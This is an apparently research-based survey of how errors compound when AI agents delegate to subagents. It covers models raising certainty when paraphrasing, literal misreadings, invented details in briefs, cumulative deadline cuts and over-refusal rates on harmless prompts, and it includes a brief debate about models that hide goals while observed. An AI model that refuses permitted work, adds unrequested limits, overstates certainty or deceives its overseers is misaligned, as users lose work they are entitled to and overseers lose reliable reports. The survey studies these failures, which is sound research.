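Comparing long and short runs on the same question was meant to remove the influence of difficulty, but the question's structure could still affect the results. A short argument may make only one or two of the possible answers look plausible, while a long argument can be found for almost any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more, whichever model was used. This objection affects the explanation more than the correlation between run length and variation, which the critic who raised it didn't dispute.

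Critics argued that the paper had emphasised the results in which larger models became less consistent, although consistency stayed the same or improved in most experiments. Sohl-Dickstein pointed to a figure in which two of three comparisons link greater intelligence to less consistent errors. One of the two is a survey in which 11 people ranked animals, well-known people, organisations and AI models by intelligence or coherence, so it measures opinions rather than errors. He concluded more modestly that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, while the effect of length is very robust. The revised summary also calls the relationship with intelligence "inconsistent".

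The last dispute is about deception. One critic said the study leaves out models that pursue a hidden goal but behave well under observation. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the framework would class such a model as biased, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. The critic replied that the model would look harmless while someone was measuring it. Both points can be true, because the hidden goal would appear as bias in the decomposition only in tests where the model acts on it.

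### From single agents to delegation chains

The study measures how one agent's final answers vary, so its terms don't exactly match those for a chain. It defines bias as the error a model repeats on one question, and it averages the squares of these errors across questions. A model that is 10 points too high on one question and 10 too low on the next has a mean squared bias of 100, although the errors have no common direction and μ is zero. In the chain's terms, the study's mean squared bias corresponds to μ² plus the variance of the task-specific shifts.

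A high variance share therefore limits both of these quantities, but only loosely. Suppose variance makes up 80% of the squared error at each handoff, and the consistent remainder repeats at every layer. The accumulated consistent error then equals the accumulated noise after 0.8/0.2 = 4 layers. With a variance share of 90%, this takes nine layers. Evidence that single agents fail mostly through noise therefore doesn't rule out that chains fail mostly through consistent error, even at depths that Claude Code allows by default.

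The experiment in which the model imitates an algorithm most closely resembles a delegation chain, because the model receives only the current position at each of 2,048 steps. The variance share rose with the number of steps, although under the simple growth laws it should fall. The model had probably learned to head for the lowest point from wherever it was, so it could correct part of an earlier error, which a subagent with only an altered brief can't do.

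Variance between runs can also hide errors that are consistent within a run. Suppose in one run out of five, the shop's debugging agent takes "checkout" to mean the mobile app, spends forty steps on the app, and briefs its coding agent accordingly. Compared with the other four runs, this looks like noise, but every step after the misreading errs in the same direction. One author acknowledged in reply to critics that the study doesn't measure whether errors within a run are related.

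Such misreadings can survive several handoffs. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), researchers planted a wrong value in messages that a weaker model relayed. Of the chains that contained the value at the third handoff, 83–100% still contained it at the sixth, depending on the message format. An error that agents merely copy adds to the deviation once, but it becomes a persistent offset if each agent builds on it, for instance by dropping more of the instructions that don't fit the misreading.

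## Shifts in certainty and meaning when models rewrite text

In the shop example, "probably" became "is" within three messages. Language models often make statements sound more certain when they rewrite them. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem and colleagues asked models to reword sentences repeatedly, then checked whether each version expressed more or less certainty than the original.

### Measuring a change in certainty

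The sentences were 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 statements from chest X-ray reports at a Boston hospital. Half of the X-ray statements were firm, such as "The right lung is clear", and half contained a hedge such as "could" or "possibly". Five models paraphrased the findings and the X-ray statements. They also rewrote the findings for a newspaper and the X-ray statements in simpler language. Three of the models were small, cheap versions of commercial products (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite), and two were open models (Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B).

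Belem and colleagues first had a model score the certainty of one sentence at a time, but it often gave the same score to a sentence with and without "strongly" added. They therefore showed GPT-5.4 mini both versions together and asked which one stated its main finding more confidently. They presented each pair in both orders, because the order can influence the model's choice. The model agreed with each of 129 human participants about as well as the participants agreed with one another.

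The researchers also tested an earlier version of the judge on sentences they had deliberately altered. It correctly identified 99 of 100 sentences made less certain and 91 of 100 made more certain. Among 100 pairs with supposedly equal certainty, it rated the new version as more certain in nine cases and less certain in four. Such errors hardly matter when models change half of all sentences, but they could create or hide a bias of a few percentage points.

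### The direction of the shift

Models changed the certainty of 37.5–75% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model and the task, and 12.5–38.3% of the medical ones. Most of the changes were slight. In the newspaper task, where changes were most common, the judge rated only 4.3–15.6% of the rewritten sentences as clearly more or less certain than the original.

When paraphrasing scientific findings, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did each about equally often. With medical statements, GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty three times as often as it lowered it, and only Llama 3.3 lowered certainty more often than it raised it. The Llama 3.3 result may depend on the judge. When Belem and colleagues scored the medical texts with a smaller model trained on human certainty ratings, Llama 3.3 raised certainty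 in 11.8% of paraphrases and lowered it in 1.2%.

Hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than firm ones, which could produce an upward shift by itself. To check this, the researchers compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain findings but lowered it for only 20–50% of the most certain. A default level of certainty near the confident end of the scale would produce this pattern, but Claude Haiku and Gemini also raised the certainty of about a fifth of the findings that were already confident. Gemini, for instance, changed "we show" to "our analysis proves".

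Shortening explains part of the effect, because dropping "may" or "the evidence suggests" saves words. But in the newspaper task, several models raised certainty in 45–55% of cases even when the length changed by at most one word. The style of science journalism is another possible cause. Human journalists' versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals in 23.9% of cases, compared with 44.3–75.3% for the models. The journalists had other information and aims, so the comparison is rough.

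### Estimating the crossover depth

The paper gives no crossover depth, but its rates allow a rough estimate. Count each rise in certainty as +1, each fall as −1 and everything else as 0. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased medical statements, 19.9% rose and 9.2% fell, so

μ = 0.199 − 0.092 = 0.107

σ² = 0.199 + 0.092 − 0.107² ≈ 0.28

*n*\* = σ²/μ² ≈ 24 layers

With 16.2% up and 2.8% down, GPT-5.4 has a μ of 0.134, a σ² of 0.17 and a crossover near 10 layers. The table applies the same calculation to all eight models in the paper's comparison of model sizes.

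| Model | News: up | News: down | Medical: up | Medical: down | Crossover for medical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% | 152 (downwards) |
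| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% | 86 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% | 11 |

Larger models aren't reliably more faithful. In the newspaper task, the share of altered sentences fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku to 55.7% with Claude Opus, but it was slightly higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.4 nano. With medical text, only the Gemini family improved with each increase in size, from 24.3% to 18.6%, but the comparison included just two Gemini models.

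In medical paraphrases, GPT-5.4 raises certainty almost six times as often as it lowers it, but in newspaper prose it lowers certainty twice as often as it raises it. The average shift, with the two tasks weighted equally, is only about −0.01 because the drifts are in opposite directions, like those of the two companies with different instruction files.

The estimates are also imprecise. With 800 sentences, the bias for Claude Haiku has a standard error of about 0.019, which puts the crossover between 13 and 58 layers. For Claude Sonnet, the bias is so close to zero that the crossover estimate of 152 layers means little.

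The scoring method and the type of text matter at least as much. By the smaller model's scores, 12.8% of Claude Haiku's medical paraphrases rose in certainty and only 0.2% fell, which would put the crossover at 7. When Claude Haiku paraphrased or summarised whole scientific abstracts, it raised the certainty of 21.0% of the claims and lowered that of about 1.8%, which would put the crossover near 5. A brief to a subagent is more like an abstract than an isolated sentence. However, Belem and colleagues didn't check their document scoring against human ratings.

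### Five rewrites in a row

All these crossover estimates assume that each layer adds a new shift of the same average size. Belem and colleagues tested something close to this assumption by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing each result with the original sentence.

When models rewrote scientific findings, most of the change came at the first rewrite, and the shares of sentences with raised and lowered certainty then levelled off. If a delegation chain behaved the same way, most of the damage would occur at the first handoff, and the bias might never grow as large as the noise. In *EAIR*, too, the finance manager's hedge mostly disappeared in the first summary.

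The certainty of medical statements kept rising with repeated rewriting. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five, while the share it had lowered stayed roughly flat. One statement changed from "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) to saying that they "may be present", and eventually that they "are present". The X-ray reports contained 4.84 hedging words per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings, so repeated rewriting had more hedges to remove. That difference alone doesn't prove that hedges caused the longer rise.

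The medical results also provide a test of the simple model. If each rewrite moved a sentence one step up or down in certainty at Claude Haiku's initial rates, regardless of earlier changes, 50% of the sentences would be more certain than the original after five rewrites and 18% would be less certain. The actual shares were 40% and about 9%. The gap between them, 31 percentage points, is close to the predicted 33, but the sentences spread out less than they would have under independent noise. Sentences that had gained certainty rarely lost it again, while those that had lost certainty were more likely to become more certain than the original. If this pattern continued in longer chains, bias could overtake noise before layer 24.

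### Always choosing the likeliest word

A model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software normally picks one at random from the more probable candidates, whereas greedy decoding always picks the most probable word. Greedy decoding increased distortion of the scientific findings by 9–20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional changes increased certainty. If random choices had caused the changes in certainty, greedy decoding should have reduced them.

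The models' most likely wording is therefore more certain than the original. Random sampling apparently hides some of this bias because it occasionally produces a less likely phrase that keeps the hedge. Someone who lowers the randomness to make a delegation chain more predictable may get briefs that vary less between runs but overstate more often. Perez and colleagues found that more randomness could strengthen the pull towards a default for other properties, such as toxicity, so this result about certainty may not apply to them.

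Greedy decoding also raises doubts about the noise in the crossover estimates. It removes nearly all variation between repeated runs on the same sentence, yet some sentences still gained certainty while others lost it or stayed the same, so these differences must come from the sentences themselves. The calculation for Claude Haiku used only one paraphrase per medical statement, so its variance of 0.28 combines differences between statements with random variation between runs.

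How much this matters depends on whether the error repeats at later layers. If half of the variance comes from the sentence itself and repeats at every handoff, the consistent error already exceeds the fresh noise at the first layer (0.011 + 0.14 against 0.14). But if the sentence's wording causes a single shift, such as the loss of its only "may", that shift can't happen again at later layers, and the crossover could come much later than estimated or never.

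Belem and colleagues considered three explanations for models' preference for wording that expresses certainty. The first was that models strengthen claims they believe, but the models' views on the scientific findings barely correlated with the changes. The second was that models have learned the conventions of different kinds of writing, since journalists often drop hedges while radiologists use graded ones. The third was that training on human preferences rewards decisive answers. The experiment can't distinguish between the last two.

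### What the request asks for

The researchers also added up to three instructions to the scientific tasks: preserve the meaning, don't invent anything, and preserve the degree of certainty. Together, the instructions reduced the share of sentences whose certainty changed from 50.6% to 40.1% in paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% in the newspaper task. Only the instruction about certainty changed the balance between increases and decreases. With all three instructions, the five models together raised the certainty of 19.4% of the paraphrases and lowered that of 20.7%, compared with 26.7% and 23.9% without them.

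An instruction can therefore remove most of the average bias and still leave two sentences in five with the wrong degree of certainty.

Other requests encourage overstatement. *Paper Pilot* (2026), which presents a system that drafts scientific manuscripts, tested this by asking two models to make carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". All 45 revisions strengthened the claims beyond the evidence. With explicit rules against overstatement, the models added no superlatives, but 60–63% of revisions were still faulty. In some of these, the models removed hedges while reformatting the text. The paper describes the test as preliminary, and the paragraphs were artificial. A manager that asks a subagent for a "clear, convincing" report could unintentionally encourage the same overstatement.

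Asking a model for accuracy may not help either. Peters and Chin-Yee tested how well ten models summarise scientific texts and found that they may omit details that limit a study's conclusions. A result for one group of patients, for example, can then seem to apply to everyone. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, the models were twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked for accuracy. An overgeneralised summary can mislead even if it keeps the original degree of certainty, because it widens the scope of the claim.

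Hedges have also become rarer in machine learning abstracts since language models came into wide use. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" hardly changed. This is consistent with models removing hedges more than they add emphasis. But authors may have changed their habits for other reasons, and nobody knows which abstracts a model had edited.

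### A pull towards moderate confidence

Not every experiment finds an upward bias in certainty. In chains of 100 messages about artificial sweeteners, Ghafouri and Ferrara found a default certainty of about 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap between the most and least certain versions shrank from 4.8 points to 0.6. With this model, the most assertive texts moved further than the most hedged ones.

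Hedged text gained certainty in both studies, but the results for confident text differed. This may be partly because models tone down extravagant claims and leave plain ones alone. The most assertive sweetener texts used phrases such as "mathematical fact", whereas a confident X-ray statement is simply that a lung is clear. But one of the sweetener texts that lost certainty used nothing stronger than words like "demonstrates" and "successfully", so this can't be the whole explanation. The model and the request also differed. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on the important parts of a message, not to paraphrase it.

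If models do remove both hedges and strong emphasis, the same tendency could make the shop owner's "probably the discount module" too certain and "never touch payment code without asking" too weak.

In another test, Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked 26 details of a short news article about library renovations. Half of the hedges were gone after one handoff, while the name of the city survived all 100. They interpret this as growing certainty, because a statement can remain after its hedge is dropped. However, the claims attributed to people in the article disappeared just as quickly. Some hedges probably disappeared along with the statements they qualified, which makes a report less complete but not more certain.

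A third text presented three views on how organisations should handle personal data, without recommending any of them. On average, fewer than one of the three views survived 100 handoffs, and most of the loss happened in the first 20. Prescriptive phrases such as "ensure" and "prioritize" rose from 1.13% to 3.08% of the text, but this rise was gradual over the whole chain, more like an accumulating bias. It averaged only about 0.02 percentage points per handoff, so it would be barely noticeable in a chain of four layers.

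### Edits that change the argument

Models that rewrite a text can change its position as well as its certainty. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from expanding the essay to correcting only the grammar.

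A separate model turned each draft into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and in largely the same direction, whichever of the three models did the editing. The movement was largest when the models had to complete or expand an essay, but still considerable when they were supposed to fix only the grammar.

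In one example, a student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars don't outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. It also added that the country isn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turned the student's doubt about the technology into a question of timing.

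Students and models worked from the same expert comments, so the comments alone can't explain why the models' changes were larger and more alike. But all the essays were about one topic, and essays on other topics might move in a different direction. The map also reflects both style and meaning. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, which could move an essay on the map without changing its conclusion. The examples of altered arguments show that some of the movement came from changes in meaning, but not how much.

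The common direction of the shifts is a bias in the vector model's sense, because the average shift across essays is far from zero. Each model edited each essay only once, so it is unknown whether the bias would accumulate over repeated edits. The edited essays clustered in a region of the map that no human-written essay had occupied. If that region is a default that the models edit toward, a second edit would shift an essay less than the first, much as the changes to scientific findings levelled off.

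In a further experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let some of them use a model. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than those by people who wrote alone. In the car essays, however, the models tended to make the argument more favourable to the technology. Models may therefore strengthen a text's position in one setting and weaken it in another, which makes it harder to name a general direction.

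Results for emotional tone also conflict. The edited car essays contained 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked older models to improve arguments, including essays from the same collection. By their measure, the English texts became more negative on average. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of measuring tone, so neither establishes a bias in tone that all models share.

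A pull toward a default length fits Huber and Niklaus's results better than a constant push to shorten or lengthen text. The models shortened the longer essays by 5% to 37% on average, but lengthened a set of very short arguments by about 40%.

Paraphrasing can only remove doubts that the text already expresses. In a delegation chain, each agent also does its own work and may have new reasons for doubt. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes a web-search agent that answers questions comparing facts, such as dates. The agent can give a polished answer without mentioning that it wasn't sure which founder the question meant, and another agent that checks only the answer never learns of the ambiguity. The paper presents this as an illustration and doesn't measure how often it happens. If every agent left out the doubts about its own step, false confidence could keep growing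 after the owner's original "probably" was gone, even where the effect of repeated paraphrasing alone would have levelled off.

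## Literal reading and invented detail

No brief spells out everything its sender wants, so the agent that receives it has to work out the rest. One possible error is literalism, which means following the words of a request but missing their implied purpose. A coding agent told to "make the discount module faster" might speed it up by removing the check for expired discount codes. An agent can also make the opposite error and fill a gap with a detail that nobody gave. For example, the shop's manager model might write that checkout has to load "in under 200 milliseconds" when the owner never gave a figure. The debugging agent would then have a target to meet and could not distinguish it from one the owner had set.

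Either habit counts as a consistent bias only if it pushes the same way across runs, tasks and layers.

### How often models take words at face value

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In one item, a mother enters her son's room at 11 a.m. and asks whether today is a holiday, meaning that he should get up. In the multiple-choice questions, the researchers deliberately included a literal reading among the wrong options. When a model answered wrongly, it chose the literal option 59.1% of the time, whereas picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33.3%.

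Models often failed the same items. In another format, a model judges whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All four models compared failed the same 24.7% of items, but based on their average scores, independent failures would have coincided on only about a tenth. Some items are harder than others, which makes failures coincide whatever their cause, but the models also tended to err in the same direction. When the correct answer was "contradiction", they gave it only 23.1% of the time and chose "entailment", which usually matched the literal reading, 53.8% of the time.

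Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, found a similar pattern in English and Mandarin Chinese. They gave eight models short written scenarios and dialogue from television comedies, then sorted the wrong answers into four categories: literal readings, wrong guesses at a hidden meaning, answers that only shared a topic with the scenario, and irrelevant answers. Literal readings were the largest category in 31 of 32 combinations of model, language and type of material. The exception was Gemini-3.5-Flash on Chinese dialogue, where it made only 18 errors.

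These shares alone are a poor guide to the bias per layer, which also depends on how often models go wrong. The table combines the shares with error rates for four cases from *PILAPS*, where a "hint" is a reply that implies more than it states.

| | Wrong answers | Literal share of wrong answers | Literal misreadings among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash, English scenarios | 1.6% | 100% | 1.6% |
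| Llama-3.2-3B, English scenarios | 42% | 69% | about 29% |
| Eight models, hints in English dialogue | 47% | 65% | 31% |
| Native speakers, hints in English dialogue | 21% | 60% | 12.5% |

Gemini made six errors in 375 answers, all from reading the text too literally. Llama's errors were more mixed, but it made this kind of error about 18 times as often as Gemini did.

To see what this means for a chain, suppose an agent reads a brief one step too literally with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the meaning unchanged. The average shift per layer is then *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the crossover depth is

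*n*\* = *p*(1 − *p*)/*p*² = (1 − *p*)/*p*

Bias overtakes noise after about 62 layers at Gemini's rate and between two and three at Llama's. Gemini's takes far longer even though its errors all point the same way. If every handoff carried the same independent risk, 6% of four-layer chains would contain a literal misreading at Gemini's rate and about 75% at Llama's.

Native speakers who misunderstood a hint in English also chose the literal reading around 60% of the time, almost as often as the models did, but they misunderstood less than half as many hints. The literal shares differed much more for irony in Chinese, where 76% of the models' errors were literal, compared with 15% of the speakers' (3 of 20). Gemini was more accurate than the average native speaker on five of the six dialogue tests, so not all language models read things literally more often than people do.

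In *VakyArth*, the pooled error rate on multiple-choice questions was 29.4%. If the 59.1% share applied to all of these errors, about 17% of all answers would be literal misreadings. Some of the errors come from the spelling. The researchers wrote the items in Latin letters, as many people type these languages, and the error rate fell to 23.5% when they used each language's own script. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, got 14% wrong.

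Sarcasm and wordplay are rare in briefs to subagents, but indirect requests are common. In the English scenarios of *PILAPS*, the eight models misread 13% of indirect requests, and 95% of those misreadings were literal. Gemini misread about 3%. A developer who applied the average rate to a chain of Gemini models would overestimate the error rate fourfold.

Asking a model to consider the speaker's intentions before answering helped somewhat. In the English scenarios, the share of errors that were literal readings fell from 79% to 73%, and accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised that share slightly, to 80%, but accuracy also rose by a percentage point, so the rate of literal misreadings hardly changed. Cao and colleagues point out that a model can avoid the literal reading and still miss the intended one, since some answers changed from the literal reading to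 another wrong one.

Both benchmarks use cases where the literal reading is usually wrong. In several *PILAPS* tasks, including irony and indirect requests, no answer option represented a wrong guess at a hidden meaning, so these tasks could seldom reveal when a model read too much into plain words. The tests can measure how often models miss an implication, but not whether they miss implications more often than they infer ones that aren't there.

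### When models read more into a request than it contains

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models err in the other direction. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro built structures of coloured blocks from instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. If a speaker asks for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" to the left of them, the natural guess is that those two are also blue. With one speaker, such guesses were always right. The other speaker's literal words were reliable, but the natural guess was right for only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had meant.

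| | Filled the gap from context, first speaker | Filled the gap from context, literal speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% |

All three models kept filling gaps most of the time, even after feedback showed that the guess was usually wrong. GPT-5.1 and Gemini responded to the feedback in their stated confidence, which was lower by 0.6 and 0.28 points on a four-point scale for the literal speaker's incomplete instructions. Claude's was lower by only 0.1.

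In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each question. With the literal speaker, a builder's guess is wrong two times in three, so asking gains about 13 points on average before the 5-point deduction. Asking the other speaker gains nothing. A builder should therefore question only the literal speaker, but none of the models followed this strategy. GPT-5.1 asked almost no questions and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini asked about 12 questions per 20 instructions and Claude about 9, regardless of who was speaking, and they got 85.6% and 89.4% right.

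The models filled gaps consistently over repeated runs, making the same kind of guess in session after session. Measured by content, the guesses have no single direction across tasks, because the guess is blue in one task and yellow in the next. But filling gaps always increases the number of unstated details. Together with the results on implied meaning, this makes it hard to call models either literal or imaginative. They filled in a colour that the previous step suggested, but they often missed a meaning that depends on social convention.

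VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) report in *Flout at Your Own Risk* that the sender matters too. In their experiment, three models each saw one side of a block structure and told a fourth, GPT-4.1-mini, how to build it. When the senders were also GPT-4.1-mini, a prompt that made the builder think about what the senders meant raised average progress on the structure from 5.8 to 8.7 percentage points. When the senders were GPT-5.4-mini, the same prompt made no clear difference (7.9 and 8.4). VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that the newer model's instructions needed less interpretation. The improvement with GPT-4.1-mini senders was only borderline significant in 40 games, and it disappeared when the builder had no tool for testing moves. If the finding holds, researchers would have to estimate the bias from literalism for each pair of sender and receiver, not for each model.

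### Literalism in a developer's documentation

The tendency can change from one model to the next, as Anthropic's advice to users shows. In its 2025 guide to the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that it had trained them to follow instructions more precisely, and that customers who missed the earlier models' "above and beyond" behaviour might have to ask for it. Anthropic writes that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, "interprets prompts literally and explicitly", particularly at lower effort settings.

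Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all its current models, lists literal instruction following as a distinguishing feature of Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but not of the newer Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. That list mainly records differences from earlier models, so the omission doesn't prove the newer ones are less literal. The guide also warns that Claude, when asked "can you suggest some changes", will sometimes suggest changes without making them.

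The advice for Fable 5 is mostly about the opposite tendency. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that the model can elaborate beyond what a task needs, and recommends explaining the intent behind a request because the model tends to do better with that context. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* says that when something is left unstated, Claude goes with its best guess at what the user wants. None of these pages gives an error rate, but they suggest that a bias measured in one version could be smaller, or even reversed, in the next.

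### Details that the user never gave

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured invented detail when a manager agent, the orchestrator, writes briefs for subagents. Each request asked for several facts, such as the release years of five titles. The orchestrator passed each title to a subagent that could search the web but saw only the orchestrator's query. For comparison, a single agent did all the searching. The researchers tested four models on both older facts, which the models could have learned in training, and facts too recent for that.

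The requests about books listed titles without identifying them as books. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it specified a medium, such as "novel", in up to 98% of its queries about older titles. Orchestrators in general added more details to their queries than single agents did to their searches. The table shows how often the medium they added was correct.

| | Single agent, older books | Single agent, new books | Orchestrator, older books | Orchestrator, new books |
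|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 63% | 93% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 28% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | (none added) | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

When orchestrators added an author's name, it was usually correct for older books and never correct for new ones. GPT-5 named authors much less often for new books, which suggests that it partly accounted for the limits of its knowledge, but it still added other details.

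A wrong detail can change the task. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of that name. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked for the "most notable film or short film" with that title. The search results pointed to the novel three times, but the subagent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 adopted that answer.

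Averaged over all four models and all types of fact, single agents were right 77% of the time on older facts and 75% on new ones. With compulsory delegation, accuracy fell from 77% to 66%. On new books, GPT-5 scored 91% alone and 60% as an orchestrator.

Invented details explain only part of this loss. GPT-5's largest drop, from 89% to 35%, was on recent economic growth figures, where subagents could fail to open a web page without telling the orchestrator. Wrong details also don't always lead to wrong answers. GPT-5 added the wrong medium for 94% of the new books where it named one, yet 60% of its answers about new books were right. Either many of the queries named no medium, or the subagents often found the right book anyway.

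A blanket ban on assumptions could make matters worse, because some added details help. For the 2016 novel *Sebring*, the orchestrator named the author, Kristen Ashley, which helped the subagent find the right work. The orchestrator consistently adds details, but the damage depends on whether it has reliable information about the subject. When it doesn't, the examples suggest that it tends to add details of something better known, such as a popular song. The published rates pool many different books, so they can't show whether the same request would produce the same wrong detail on every run.

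### Whether the errors grow with depth

No experiment appears to have followed literal misreadings or invented details through several layers of delegation. Their growth is therefore a matter of reasoning.

If no later agent can recover the owner's purpose after one agent drops it, a chain can lose that purpose only once. The share of chains that have lost it then follows the retention formula, so that share grows more and more slowly.

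But every new brief adds implications. "Make the discount module faster" implies that customers should still get the right discount. If the debugging agent decides to store prices temporarily to save time, its brief to the coding agent implies that the stored prices must change when the real ones do. Suppose each brief has three such implications and the reader has a 10% chance of missing each one. Each handoff then loses 0.3 implications on average, for a total of 1.2 after four layers and 3 after ten. In this case the loss grows in proportion to depth, as a bias does.

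*AppSci-Bench* shows one way such losses can happen. Managers left out field names most often in the compliance-review tasks, where the format of the incoming data was described in the manager's own standing instructions but not in the specification. A fact the manager needs to understand the task is at risk whenever it is missing from the text the manager passes on, and this can happen at every layer.

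The loss of implied purpose might still slow down further along a chain, because tasks usually become narrower and a narrow task may leave less unsaid. In the office tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, most of the limits that were lost disappeared at the first handoff. Those limits were explicit, though, and implied purposes may not follow the same pattern.

Invented details accumulate only if agents keep adding new ones, and a more detailed brief leaves fewer gaps to fill. If a brief leaves ten decisions open and each agent settles a fifth of those that remain, the first agent settles two, the second 1.6, and four agents together about six. The total then levels off, much as brief lengths do when they approach a default. However, Anthropic's field guide notes that more work brings up more unknowns. If each agent's work opens as many decisions as it settles, the total rises steadily with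 depth.

The number of invented details could even rise faster, because the next agent can't tell an invented detail from a requirement. The invented limit of 200 milliseconds might lead the debugging agent to tell the coding agent to store prices, and the coding agent would then have to choose how long to keep them. If each invented detail led to half a new one per layer on average, one would become about five after four layers. The rate of one half is arbitrary, and nobody has measured the real one.

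Literalism and invention are opposite errors, but they don't cancel out when they occur at different layers. In the search for *The Calamity Club*, the orchestrator read too much into the request and called the work a film. The subagent took that literally and kept to the word "film" although the evidence pointed to a novel. A single agent is less likely to combine these errors because it can still see the user's request and knows which assumptions it made. A subagent that doesn't know the purpose of a task has less reason to question a detail that doesn't serve that purpose.

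## Added caution and exceeding the request

An agent can also change a figure that the brief does contain. Suppose the shop owner gives an AI manager 10 days to repair the checkout. The manager reserves a tenth of the time for checking the result, so it gives its subagent 9 days. If that agent and the three below it do the same, the deadline after five layers is

10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9 days

Each reserve is sensible on its own, but together they take up four of the ten days, and the last agent may skip tests to finish on time. If each manager instead shortened or lengthened the deadline by 10% at random, most of the changes would offset each other. Only one chain in 32 would have five cuts in a row, and the typical error after five layers would be about 22%.

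The simple growth laws require errors that add up, so percentage changes, which multiply, are converted to logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a 10% cut is a shift of −0.105 (the natural logarithm of 0.9), however many days remain. A random error of 10% has a standard deviation of about 0.1 on this scale, which grows to 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22, over five layers.

| Layers | Deadline after repeated 10% cuts | Total shift on the logarithmic scale | Spread from random 10% errors |
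|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 days | −0.105 | 10% |
| 2 | 8.1 days | −0.211 | 14% |
| 3 | 7.3 days | −0.316 | 17% |
| 4 | 6.6 days | −0.421 | 20% |
| 5 | 5.9 days | −0.527 | 22% |

If managers cut the deadline by 10% on average, with a random scatter of 10%, the crossover depth is 0.1²/0.105², or about 0.9, so bias is already the larger error at the first layer. The average cut stays at 10% at every layer, but a researcher who measured the loss in days could think the bias was leveling off, because the first manager removes a whole day and the fifth only two thirds of a day.

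### Refusals, warnings and risk aversion

Most measurements of caution in language models count refusals of harmless requests, and the rates vary greatly with the subject. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of them, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer process. The models refused 0.4–2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older collection, but 15.2–45.2% of those in the harder FalseReject.

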